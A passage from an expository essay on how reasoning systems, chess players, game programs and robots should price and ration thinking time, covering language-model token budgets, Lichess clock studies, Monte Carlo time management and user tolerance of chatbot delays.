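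The absolute size of CLEAR's price has no meaning. When Wan and colleagues changed the scale on which the program measures progress, the price changed in proportion and accuracy hardly changed. The budget and the whole batch of questions determine the price, so the program needs no outside information to set it, but it can't set the price from a single question.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, remove even this requirement when the system is in use. Their system measures compute in complete responses and takes a majority vote among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of them. Using a training set, they look for the penalty per response that makes the average number of responses match the budget. They then train a small classifier to predict how many responses are worth generating at that penalty, based on the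 question's text and a quick estimate of the model's uncertainty. On competition mathematics with an average budget of two responses per question, DeepSeek-V3 reached 56.2% accuracy, against 51.7% when every question got two responses.

The classifier takes one question at a time as input, without the budget or the other questions. The engineers accounted for other demands on compute when they calculated the price beforehand, so the price is designer-set. This works as long as future questions resemble the training set. If they become harder, the classifier may request more responses for each and exceed the budget, because the price doesn't rise as the budget runs out.

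### Teaching a model to ration

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, train the language model itself to divide a token budget among several questions. They treat this as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack a bag of limited capacity with the items that have the greatest total value. The bag's capacity is the token budget. For each question, the model chooses one item, from skipping the question to reasoning at length. An item's weight is its length in tokens, and its value is the score it receives. The model sees all the questions at the start but must answer them in order, and an item's actual weight becomes clear only as the model writes.

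Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to label each question, before working on it, with the predicted length of its solution (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or with a decision to skip it. In the second, it practises on sets of three questions that share a budget of 1,024 tokens, and the program cuts it off when the budget runs out. The model earns one point for a question if its answer is correct and it predicted the right length range. The reward contains no per-token penalty. But if the model uses too many tokens on the first question, it loses points on the third, so training can teach it an opportunity cost that isn't written into the reward.

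The test papers mixed GSM8K, harder competition problems and AIME. "Hard" papers put the more difficult questions earlier, while "medium" papers had the same questions in a more mixed order. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and report these average scores out of 3:

| Model | Medium, 1,024 tokens | Hard, 1,024 tokens | Medium, 512 tokens | Hard, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
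| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after training | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

With 512 tokens, the small trained model beat much larger ones that had only received instructions about the budget. Training had evidently made it better at answering the questions as well as at rationing tokens. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, when scarcity hardly mattered, it still earned about 38% of the points on hard papers, against 21% for the original model.

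The effect of question order is better evidence of rationing, since the order doesn't change how hard the questions are. On hard papers with 512 tokens, the original model scored 73% less than when the same questions ran from easy to hard. The trained model scored only 14% less. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without the length labels, rewarding only correct answers. It scored slightly higher than the version with labels at 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, but lower at 512, with 0.68 against 0.93 on hard papers. Predicting how many tokens each question needs therefore seems to help most when the budget is smaller than in training.

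### Seven models take an exam

Without such training, reasoning models ration tokens badly. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two DeepSeek-V4 models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model received all the questions, their point values and a total token budget, and was told to maximise its score. It could skip questions, take them in any order and return to them. The exams used 50 sets of questions for each length, repeated with different orders and point values.

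The models mostly worked through the questions from top to bottom. The correlation between a question's place on the page and its place in the model's working order was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The next table shows how the number of tokens used on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and point value. It also shows the share of questions that the five open-weight models seriously attempted and, across all seven models, the difference in score compared with solving each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

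| Questions in exam | Tokens and position | Tokens and difficulty | Tokens and points | Questions attempted | Score compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 | 80% | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 | 61% | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 | 40% | −5.0 points |

As exams got longer, the models used a larger share of their tokens on the early questions and reached a smaller share of the later ones. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse than they would have with the budget split equally among the questions. This comparison slightly favors the equal split, because a model that solves questions separately also avoids confusing one with another.

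Fan and colleagues also checked whether the models chose questions that offered many points per token. They estimated how many tokens each question needed from a separate attempt with a limit of 40,960 tokens. In exams of 10 questions with random point values, the models' choices matched the best questions no better than random choices would. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve in the separate attempt. The test is demanding because a model can't be sure beforehand how many tokens a question will take or whether it can solve it. But the models also largely ignored the point values, which they were given.

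A prompt to plan the budget wisely led the open-weight models to attempt more questions. With 20 questions, they seriously attempted 54% instead of 40%. The extra attempts did not go to the more valuable questions, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models also kept to the printed order when it hurt their scores. In one version the easiest questions carried the most points, and putting the hardest ones first lowered the two DeepSeek models' scores by 16 to 19 points on average. Most of the open-weight models lost little or nothing. In a further test on computer code, the four models tested followed the printed order almost perfectly.

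The exam paper gave the models the budget, the competing questions and their values, so these failures don't come from a lack of information about the outside world. The models lacked a way to use this information to set a shadow price, and ROI-Reasoning suggests that training can supply one. A controller with a shared budget therefore has to take account of the other questions in the batch, but nothing outside it. If some questions have yet to arrive, the controller also needs a forecast of future demand, or a price set by someone who has such a forecast.

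### When the price follows the load

Compute is scarcer when many people use a server at once. Barazandeh and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor produced three times as many tokens per second in total, but it generated each answer that involved thinking at about half the speed. The share of these answers that finished within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. A fixed price per token would not have risen with the load.

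Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, calculate how load affects the cost of a token. In their model, questions reach a server at random and wait their turn, so a longer answer delays everyone behind it. They choose a token budget for each type of question to maximise

α × average accuracy − average time from arrival to answer

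where α is the number of seconds of delay that one correct answer is worth. If every question takes equally long and the server is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, their formulas imply that one extra second of reasoning per question lengthens the average time by

1 + ρ/(1 − ρ) + ρ²/(2(1 − ρ)²) seconds.

This is 2.5 seconds when the server is busy half the time and 50.5 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. The best budget when the server is quiet can therefore be far too large when it is busy, even for identical questions. The model does not estimate how much people mind the delay, so whoever sets α has to decide that.

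The calculation requires how often questions arrive, the mix of question types and the time each takes. Ozbas and Bastopcu treat these as known and constant, so an operator could compute the budgets once and install them. If the load changes during the day, the operator could send each model the current price of a token. The price is supplied to the model, which can respond to it without information about the other users or the reason for the change.

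A language model can decide whether to keep reasoning from the current token price alone if reasoning improves the answer steadily and the model can stop at any moment, because it can quit when the price rises. The current price may not be enough if the benefit comes only at the end. Suppose a proof needs 20,000 tokens and would raise the chance of success by 0.3, but half a proof is worthless. At a price of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the proof costs 0.2 and seems worth starting. If the price rises to 0.04 halfway through, the second half alone costs 0.4, so a model that uses only the current price will spend 0.1 on the first half and then stop. To avoid this, it must predict the load over the next 20,000 tokens, which requires estimating other users' demand. The operator could make that prediction instead and quote a price at the start that holds until the proof is finished.

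## Chess players on a clock

A chess clock gives each player a limited amount of time for a whole game, and a player who runs out of time loses. Time spent on one move is unavailable for later moves, so each second has a shadow price, like a token in a shared budget, although a chess player can't see the later positions in advance. A better move raises the chance of winning and less time on the clock lowers it, so researchers can measure both the benefit and the cost of thinking as changes in the chance of winning, without having to choose an exchange rate between time and move quality.

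In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analyzed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games that people played on the website Lichess in 2019. The games had 11 time controls. In a "180+2" game, for example, each player starts with 180 seconds and gets two more after each move they make.

### What more thinking is worth

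To estimate the benefit of thinking, Russek and colleagues compared two searches by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A search to depth 1 looks one move ahead and stands in for playing without much thought. A search to depth 15 stands in for careful thought. They converted Stockfish's evaluations into U, a chance of winning between 0 and 1 that ignores the clocks. The benefit of computation is then

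ΔU = U(best move after deep search) − U(move preferred by shallow search)

where both values of U come from the deep search. If the shallow search picks a move worth 0.50 and the deep search finds one worth 0.54, the benefit is 0.04. If both pick the same move, the benefit is zero, however complicated the position.

In every time control, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. As the benefit increased from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in 60-second games and 6.7 seconds in 600-second games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, but the difference was modest.

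A player can't know the true benefit of a search before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit. For each of five candidate moves, they treated the result of the deep search as a normal distribution centred on the shallow evaluation, and averaged the benefit over the possible results. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the true benefit did. Even among positions where the true benefit was zero, people thought longer when the expected benefit was higher. However, the calculation uses some information that a player wouldn't have before doing the deep search, because the width of each distribution comes from the gap between the two searches.

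### What a second costs

For the cost, Russek and colleagues estimated a function V(T,U), the observed chance of winning for a player with T seconds left and a position worth U. They sorted moves into bins, each covering three seconds of clock time and 0.03 of U, and counted how often the player to move went on to win. If a bin contained 2,000 moves and the player won after 900 of them, V would be 0.45. The cost of spending Δ seconds is approximately

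c(Δ) = V(T,U) − V(T − Δ,U)

Suppose V is 0.45 with 60 seconds left and 0.42 with 48 seconds left in the same position. Twelve seconds of thought then cost 0.03. The exact test for whether a computation is worthwhile is whether V(T − Δ, U + ΔU) is at least V(T, U), meaning that the better position makes up for the lost time.

The two players' clocks usually run down together, so a player with 20 seconds left often benefits from facing an opponent who is also short of time. Simply comparing high and low clocks would therefore understate the cost of time. Russek and colleagues dealt with this by using only moves where the opponent had at least 60 seconds left, or 30 seconds in 60+0 games. This means they measured the cost of falling behind on the clock against an opponent who has ample time.

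The figures still come from observational data. Players who are low on time may be weaker, or may have had a harder game so far, and V doesn't account for their ratings. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, estimated a similar function from another set of Lichess games, using both clocks as inputs and fitting it separately for five skill levels. This reduces the problem but can't remove every difference between hurried and unhurried players.

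The measured cost rises faster than in proportion to the time spent, and it is higher when less time remains. Russek and colleagues illustrate this shape with a simple formula:

c = a(Δ/T)^b

Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the longest time worth spending, T(ΔU/a)^(1/b). With a = 1, b = 2 and a benefit of 0.04, this is a fifth of the remaining time, so a player should spend at most 12 seconds when 60 remain and 30 when 150 remain. If the benefit quadruples to 0.16, these limits double to 24 and 60 seconds. With a constant cost per second, the limits would quadruple and would not depend on the time left.

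These limits apply to a computation that delivers its whole benefit at the end. The formula is less suitable for a player who decides each second whether to keep thinking. Applied to each of the 12 seconds separately, with T updated after each, it gives a total cost of only about 0.004 instead of 0.04. The measured cost doesn't have this flaw, because the drop in V from 60 seconds to 48 is the sum of the twelve one-second drops.

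The cost of time also depends on the position. Howard points out that when a player is certain to lose, more time has no benefit and no cost. But a player with a winning position and ten seconds left has a lot to lose. The time cost in chess therefore isn't separable, because using the same five seconds can decide one game and have no effect on another.

### How well people respond to the cost

Russek and colleagues next calculated how long people would think if they followed the measured cost exactly. Average thinking times would rise with the benefit of thinking, but less and less steeply, and would be longer in games with more starting time or a larger increment. Real players showed all these patterns. But the comparison doesn't show whether people think for the right number of seconds, because the predicted times depend on how long each computation takes a person. Russek and colleagues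 set this by multiplying Stockfish's search times by 20,000, a factor they were free to choose.

The match is also weaker within a single game. The measured cost implies that players should speed up steadily as their time runs down, but they were slowest at intermediate clock readings. They probably moved quickly at the start because they had memorised openings, which make early thinking less useful to people than Stockfish's searches suggest. Players also adjusted their pace to the time left less than they should have. Their thinking times differed between time controls even when the time left, the position value and the benefit of thinking were the same, which the measured cost does not explain. They may have learned a typical pace for each kind of game instead of responding fully to the clock.

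Howard tested directly whether people stop thinking at the right moment. For a player who does, the last second of thought should raise the chance of winning by as much as losing that second from the clock lowers it. To estimate the benefit of extra time, Howard matched moves by the same player, at the same turn and with a similar evaluation, in games with slightly different time limits. Players thought longer under the longer limit, and Howard measured how much their moves improved. Howard estimated the loss from the slope of the value function.

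In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, an extra second of thought helped a player about half as much as losing that second from the clock hurt. Howard roughly estimates that players in these games spent about 40% too long thinking. The excess came mainly from weaker players and from moments when time was already short. Howard found no clear evidence that the strongest fifth of players overthought in any time control.

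In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when ten seconds remain. The alert added no information, because players could already see their clocks, but they moved faster after it and their average mistake grew by about 0.37 pawns. According to Howard's estimates, the saved time was probably worth more than the lost quality, although some players may have sped up too much. Having the relevant number available didn't ensure that players used it well, as with the language models that didn't use the point values on their exam.

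### Why the average reward rate fails in chess

In research on foraging, psychology and neuroscience, the usual stand-in for the cost of time is the average reward rate, the amount of reward an agent normally gets per second. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, use it to explain when an animal should act from habit and when it should stop to plan. Habit is fast but can be out of date, while planning is slow but more accurate. In their model, the animal plans if the value of perfect information about an action exceeds

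average reward per second × seconds of planning

An animal that usually finds one piece of food every ten seconds loses 0.3 pieces, on average, by planning for three seconds. If food becomes twice as common, it loses 0.6 pieces in the same time. The animal can estimate the rate at which it finds food with a moving average of its recent rewards, so it doesn't need to predict what it would have done with the time.

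The reward rate can measure the cost of thinking because the agent can use a saved second to earn more reward. *Performance-gated deliberation* describes a long sequence of trials, in which the reward rate is the total reward divided by the total time. Deciding earlier usually shortens a trial, so the agent fits more trials into the same period. If the next trial started at a fixed time regardless, deciding early would gain nothing and the reward rate would no longer measure the cost of thinking.

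Even in repeated tasks, the rate depends on what the agent does with its time. Suppose a forager repeatedly spends ten seconds gathering a berry, then finds a nut that takes ten seconds to open and is worth two berries. If it always ignores the nuts, it earns 0.1 berries per second. If it always opens them, it earns three berries in 20 seconds, or 0.15 per second. At the higher rate, the ten seconds spent on a nut cost 1.5 berries. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* divides this cost into an opportunity cost, here the 1.0 berries the forager could have gathered elsewhere, and an "apportionment cost", here the other 0.5, which comes from how the forager splits its time between nuts and everything else. The nut is still worth opening because its value of two berries exceeds the total cost.

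Russek and colleagues argue that the average reward rate isn't a valid measure of the cost of time in chess, because a player aims to checkmate the opponent before time runs out, not to maximize reward per second. Someone who wins half their games and uses the full 600 seconds in each earns about 0.0008 wins per second. Ten seconds would then always cost about 0.008 wins, whether the player had 300 seconds left or only 15, even though in the second case just five seconds would remain for the rest of the game. Unused seconds also have no value after checkmate, because they don't carry over to the next game.

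A player who wanted to win as many games as possible in one evening would also have some reason to consider the reward rate, since quicker games leave time for more of them. That would add a cost to thinking beyond the risk of running short of time in the current game.

The observed thinking times also don't fit a constant rate, which would make the time worth spending rise in a straight line with the benefit. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that the curve could flatten for other reasons, because response times often grow more and more slowly as a choice gets harder. But this wouldn't explain why people also think longer when the game allows more time.

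### How game programs divide their time

Game-playing programs face the same problem, and many of them solve it without calculating a cost per second. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, start from a simple rule:

time for next move = remaining time / expected number of remaining moves

A program that divides its remaining time evenly among the moves it expects to make will spend half a second on a move when it has 30 seconds and 60 moves left. This would be a good rule if every move benefited equally from thought. Baier and Winands tested several ways to improve on it, using anytime programs that choose moves by simulating many possible continuations. Some of these methods give more time to a certain phase of the game, and others adjust the length of a search based on its progress.

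The most successful strategy, called STOP, ends a search when the leading move is unlikely to change. Suppose a program plays whichever move has the most simulations, and it has run 700 of 1,000 planned simulations, 450 of them on the leading move and 120 on the runner-up. The runner-up couldn't catch up even if it got all 300 remaining simulations, so continuing wouldn't change this decision. STOP assumes that the runner-up will get only some of the remaining simulations, which lets it end the search even earlier, at a small risk of missing a change.

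Stopping a search only when its result was certain didn't help in Go. On a 13×13 board with 30 seconds per game, the program won 25.3% of its games against a standard opponent, GNU Go, compared with 25.5% under the simple rule. It spent the saved time at the end of the game, where the time was less useful. When Baier and Winands doubled the planned search times, so that the program would use its expected savings earlier, the program won 36.7%. The full STOP strategy won 39.1%. A program that spent the same amount of time on every move won 27.6% with about the same total time, and needed 63% more time to match STOP.

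The value of time late in the game varied greatly between games. To measure it, Baier and Winands gave both players one second per move, then cut one player's time to a tenth of a second per move about ten turns before the usual end. The last column of the table shows how often the player with less time won. The other columns show the results of two strategies against the simple rule, where 50% would mean no improvement.

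| Game | Extra time for a chosen phase | STOP | A tenth of the time near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 57.0% | 65.0% | 49.1% |
| Othello | 53.2% | 54.8% | 49.0% |
| Breakthrough | 49.7% | 58.2% | 36.6% |
| Catch the Lion | 51.2% | 60.4% | 31.4% |

In Connect-4 and Othello, cutting thinking time near the end by 90% made no detectable difference, because earlier moves had often settled the result. In Breakthrough (a race to the far side of the board) and Catch the Lion (a small version of Japanese chess), a player can still fall into a trap near the end. Saving a second for the endgame is therefore worth much more in these two games, and moving time away from it didn't help.

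A strategy can also work for a reason its designers didn't have in mind. One strategy gave the program extra time when it was losing, and it raised the win rate in Go to 29.9%. But its best setting treated any estimated winning chance below 60% as losing, which includes most of the opening. When Baier and Winands used the same timetable regardless of who was ahead, the program did just as well, winning 31.3% of games, so the benefit came from spending more time early.

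Baier and Winands chose the settings for these strategies by win rate, as Russell did with the time cost in untimed Othello. In timed games, though, a program that wastes time has less left for later moves, so its win rate reflects the cost of time. Google DeepMind used the same approach to prepare its Go program, AlphaGo, for its match against the champion Lee Sedol. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) describes how the team tuned a formula that divides the remaining time among moves, giving the most to those around a chosen point in the game. The tuned version, which thought longest at around move 150, won 66.5% of its games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move.

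A program can also learn to manage its clock without such a formula. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small neural network to choose the number of simulations before each move in timed versions of Hex and Go. The network receives the board, both clocks and the game program's own evaluation, and it learns only from the results of games. In Hex, its average score was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for the best fixed number of simulations and 0.46 for the best hand-designed rule. In Go, it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the best fixed number and 0.50 for the best hand-designed rule. The same network chose mostly short searches when the clock allowed little time, and chose long ones much more often when the clock allowed plenty.

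Muppidi and colleagues also changed what happened when time ran out. In the main Hex games, a program with no time left continued to play, but without searching. Under that rule, the best fixed choice was 128 simulations per move, even though it would empty the smallest clock on the third move. When running out of time meant losing at once, the network scored 0.89 on average against that fixed choice. The cost of thinking at a clock reading of 100 therefore depends on the rules, and the controller's designer has to take them into account or let the controller learn from games that use them.

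### What the clock reading leaves to the value function

The query in chess is the position on the board, and it doesn't determine the cost of thinking. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues show this in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, using two positions that occurred thousands of times on Lichess. Deep search raised the chance of winning by about 0.15 in the first position and made no difference in the second. People thought longer about the same position when they had more time, and the increase was much larger in the first. More time also improved their moves in the first position, but not in the second.

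The controller therefore needs the clock reading as well as the position. At run time, it reads the clock and uses a table of V(T,U), estimated beforehand, to convert seconds into chances of winning. All it has to predict about the clock is that 12 seconds of thought will turn 60 seconds into 48, which it can do without predicting the next 30 moves.

The table can replace that prediction because it already contains the average results of many such continuations. It reflects how many moves usually remain, how often they are difficult, and how well people play them in a hurry. Hurried play matters because players choose different moves under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared two models trained to predict human moves, only one of which was given clock information. This information improved accuracy by 0.73 percentage points overall and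 by 2.45 points when very little time was left. The table also reflects how often opponents make mistakes and how well they exploit those of a hurried player.

A single number can't describe everything about a position. For example, a player who is ahead can trade pieces to simplify the rest of the game, which might reduce the time needed later. Howard found that adding information about captures only slightly improved the prediction of who would win when the model already included both clocks and Stockfish's evaluation. For ordinary online games, the clocks and the evaluation seem to contain most of the information the controller needs.

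The averages are unreliable when the players or circumstances differ from those in the data. A program that can play 40 good moves in ten seconds would greatly overestimate the cost of time if it used a table based on human games. The table from Russek and colleagues, who excluded cases where the opponent had only three seconds left, would also mislead a player in that situation. Adding the opponent's clock as an input, as Howard did, would fix this without requiring a forecast of the game. An opponent who is unusually strong in time trouble is harder to handle, because neither clock shows that strength. The controller would need that opponent's record, or a table estimated from games against similar players.

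## A user waiting for the result

When a program thinks longer about a user's request, the user waits longer, whereas a chess player who thinks too long runs short of their own time. The simplest case is an errand, because thinking longer and taking a longer route both lengthen the wait, so a controller can measure both in seconds and compare them.

### A robot sent for a drink

O'Ceallaigh and Ruml, in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give the example of a robot that fetches a beer. They judge a planner by its goal achievement time, the total time from the start of the first search until the robot reaches its goal, and they equate this with the user's wait. If the robot finishes planning before it moves, then

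goal achievement time = planning time + travel time

Suppose the robot can find a 75-second route after 5 seconds of search, or a 60-second route after 30 seconds. It should stop searching after 5 seconds, for a total of 80 seconds instead of 90, because the other 25 seconds of search would save only 15 seconds of travel.

If both routes begin with the same corridor, which takes 15 seconds to cross, the robot can set off after 5 seconds and keep searching as it moves. If it then stops at the end of the corridor for the 10 seconds it needs to finish the longer search, it arrives after 5 + 15 + 10 + 45 = 75 seconds, compared with 80 seconds by the longer route. The extra search still takes 25 seconds, but only the 10 seconds of standing still add to the wait. If the corridor took up 25 seconds of the same 60-second trip, the extra search would add nothing to the wait, and the robot would arrive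 after 65 seconds.

The robot can calculate this cost from its map and speed. It doesn't need a measure of how much the user dislikes waiting, because a user who minds twice as much would still want the same route. But the designer has assumed that the user is waiting from the moment of the request, and saving 15 seconds has no value if the user won't be home for an hour.

When an agent plans while moving, a slower action can be the better one. Cserna, Ruml and Frank (2017), in *Planning Time to Think*, compare this to slowing down on a motorway to study a map before an important exit. On a simulated road with turnings the agent couldn't undo, their planner slowed down before the decision points and reached the goal sooner than a standard planner that always took the fastest action. A separable time cost can't represent this choice, because the time available for thinking depends on the action.

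### When the robot should stand still

O'Ceallaigh and Ruml's method, Mo'RTS, decides whether to set off along the path that looks best or to pause and continue searching. It pauses if

B > t

where t is the length of the pause and B is the expected reduction in the time needed to reach the goal. Mo'RTS calculates B much as Russell calculated the benefit of a search step in Othello, by averaging how far a rival path might overtake the current favourite. Russell's benefit was in points, so Russell had to tune the time cost, but here both sides are in seconds and there is nothing to tune.

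Mo'RTS uses the past errors in its forecasts to estimate how much they could still change. Suppose the favourite should take 100 seconds and the rival 104, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 seconds. A one-second pause would take the search a quarter of the way to the goal. In Cserna and colleagues' version of the method, the variance of each forecast's possible shift is then a quarter of the forecast's original variance, which gives a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The benefit B is about 1.3 seconds, so the robot should pause. If each forecast's original standard deviation were 5 seconds instead of 10, B would be about 0.2 seconds and the robot should go. The formula in the original paper has the fraction the other way round, so a pause without any search would seem to change the forecasts most. The later version correctly gives such a pause no benefit.

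Once Mo'RTS decides to move, it also chooses how many steps of its path to commit to, and may stop early where more search looks useful. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml tested it on four small mazes against A*, which finds a shortest route before it moves, and Dynamic f̂, the planner that Mo'RTS extends. The times below are measured in robot moves, and each pause lasts as long as one move.

| Maze | A*, pauses | A*, total time | Dynamic f̂, total time | Mo'RTS, pauses | Mo'RTS, total time |
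|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 90 | 166 | 5,322 | 82 | 241 |
| Single wall | 43 | 102 | 717 | 62 | 140 |
| Scattered obstacles | 27,180 | 29,578 | 2,997 | 1 | 2,997 |
| Slalom | 27 | 177 | 638 | 6 | 161 |

Among scattered obstacles, A* took 27,180 units of time to find a route of 2,398 moves. Mo'RTS took a route about 600 moves longer but arrived in a tenth of the time. Thinking first worked better in the nested dead ends, where Dynamic f̂ moved too soon and kept getting stuck. Mo'RTS paused to think 82 times there and finished about 22 times faster than Dynamic f̂.

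Mo'RTS also did well on four larger problems: a map from a commercial video game, a sliding-tile puzzle and two simulated games. On each, it matched the better of its two parts, the rule for pausing and the rule for committing to steps. A* remained hard to beat on the map. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml write that their bell-curve model of how forecasts change seemed remarkably poor, and that they were surprised the method worked so well. Their results, like the Othello results, count positions and leave out the time spent on metareasoning.

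### Thinking before the request arrives

A program can shorten the wait further by starting work before the user asks. *Principles and applications of continual computation* (Horvitz, 2001) studies how a system should use idle time to prepare for problems it may soon receive. Nobody is waiting yet, so this thinking doesn't delay anyone, but it has an opportunity cost because the system could have used the time to prepare for a different request.

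In the simplest case, the user will make one request. Request i has probability p_i and takes t_i seconds to compute, and each idle second spent on it saves one second later. If the system spends a_i idle seconds on each request, the expected wait is

Σ p_i (t_i − a_i)

If request i has probability p_i, one more second of idle time spent on it shortens the expected wait by p_i seconds. Horvitz's rule is to spend idle time on the most likely request until it is solved, then on the next most likely, and so on.

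Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user will ask for a summary that takes 10 seconds to compute, a 30% chance that they will ask for a budget analysis that takes 40 seconds, and a 10% chance that they will ask for something that needs no computing. Without preparation, the expected wait is 18 seconds. If the system spends 10 idle seconds preparing the summary, the expected wait falls to 12 seconds, but if it spends them on the analysis, the wait falls only to 15. The system should prepare the summary first because it is the more likely request, even though the analysis accounts for more of the expected wait. To choose the order, the system only has to rank the requests by probability.

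The ranking can change if the cost of delay differs between requests. If each second of delay for request i has cost k_i, Horvitz's rule puts the request with the highest p_i × k_i first. If the cost per second is three times as high for the analysis as for the summary, the analysis scores 0.9 and the summary 0.6, so the analysis comes first. The controller then needs estimates of both the probability of each request and the cost of delaying it.

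In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. They split mathematics problems into background facts and a question. The model first received only the facts and wrote down inferences that might be useful. Once the question arrived, it needed about a fifth as many tokens to reach the same accuracy as it did without these notes. On the easier problems, the advantage was larger when the question was easier to predict from the facts. The advantage disappeared when the model could use many tokens after the question arrived, possibly because the notes distracted it.

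Lin and colleagues found that preparing one set of notes for ten questions cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5. They assumed that a token generated while the user waits costs ten times as much as one generated in idle time. They based this tenfold difference on the higher price of fast computing, and did not measure how much users mind waiting.

### What waiting does to chatbot users

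With a chatbot, a longer wait may lead to a better answer, so the decision depends on the quality of the answer as well as the seconds spent waiting. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* gives an example from tests in which chatbots read eye charts.

| Model and mode | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, Fast | 64.1% | 8 seconds |
| Grok, Thinking | 96.6% | 85 seconds |
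| GPT, Fast | 97.0% | 70 seconds |
| GPT, Thinking | 93.3% | 104 seconds |

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports approximate waits because people timed the trials with a stopwatch. Grok's Thinking mode took 77 seconds longer and raised the chance of a correct answer by 32.5 percentage points. It was worth using if a correct answer was worth waiting at least 77/0.325 seconds for, or about four minutes. GPT's Thinking mode was slower and slightly less accurate, so even a very patient user had no reason to choose it for this task.

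In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied how much people mind such waits, using 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Because hard questions often take longer, they measured whether an answer was slow for its length and model, and checked the results using days when a model was slow for everyone. Visitors asked a second question 23.1% of the time on average, and doubling the wait lowered that by about 1.3 percentage points.

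Most of this loss came from very long waits. Visitors were about equally likely to continue across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, they were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. A constant cost per second fitted to the average would therefore be too high for ordinary waits and too low for the longest ones.

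The pattern was different among 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free service that recorded conversations with users' consent. The median reply took 6 seconds. Compared with how often they continued after the fastest tenth of replies, users were 1.4 percentage points less likely to continue after the second-fastest tenth and 2.2 points less likely after the slowest. Most of the loss came from fairly small delays, so an operator can't assume that users will tolerate the same wait on one service as on another.

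Follow-up questions are an imperfect measure of the cost, since people may also leave because they have what they need. Judgements of quality can be even less reliable. On compar:IA, slower answers won no more votes, but the same stored answers won 57% of decisive votes when their text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared almost at once. An operator who tuned delays to win votes could end up slowing the display of finished answers.

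In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed the first word of a language model's answers by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The 240 participants rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds than after the longer waits, with averages of 5.76, 6.09 and 6.11 out of 7. The delay had no detectable effect on how often they used the model. But they were paid to complete set tasks, so they were less free to give up than an ordinary user.

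People were less patient with conversational characters. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which slower replies reduced trust and willingness to continue, and most participants would choose the fastest system. Users may find a pause thoughtful in a writing assistant but awkward in a spoken conversation.

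Delay may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision to remove ChatGPT's router for free users and subscribers to its $5 plan, about four months after introducing it with GPT-5. The router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. According to a source in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, it had reduced the number of daily users because the reasoning models were slow. This is weak evidence about the effect of delay, since the router also changed which model people got.

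### A price for each minute

To decide whether a better answer is worth the wait, a controller needs both in the same unit. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, use dollars and score each answer by its total cost:

charge for the model + (price per second × seconds of waiting) + (price of an error, if the answer is wrong)

One study compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting cost nothing, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose a thousandfold, to $10. The study measured how long the models took but assumed the price of waiting.

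*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user's time is worth $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and estimates the wait by dividing the number of generated tokens by the model's speed. For one model on a set of computer tasks, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at every setting they compared. Starting with low effort and retrying at high effort after a failure cost 4.8% less than always using the highest effort, counting only the model charges, and 19.5% less with waiting included.

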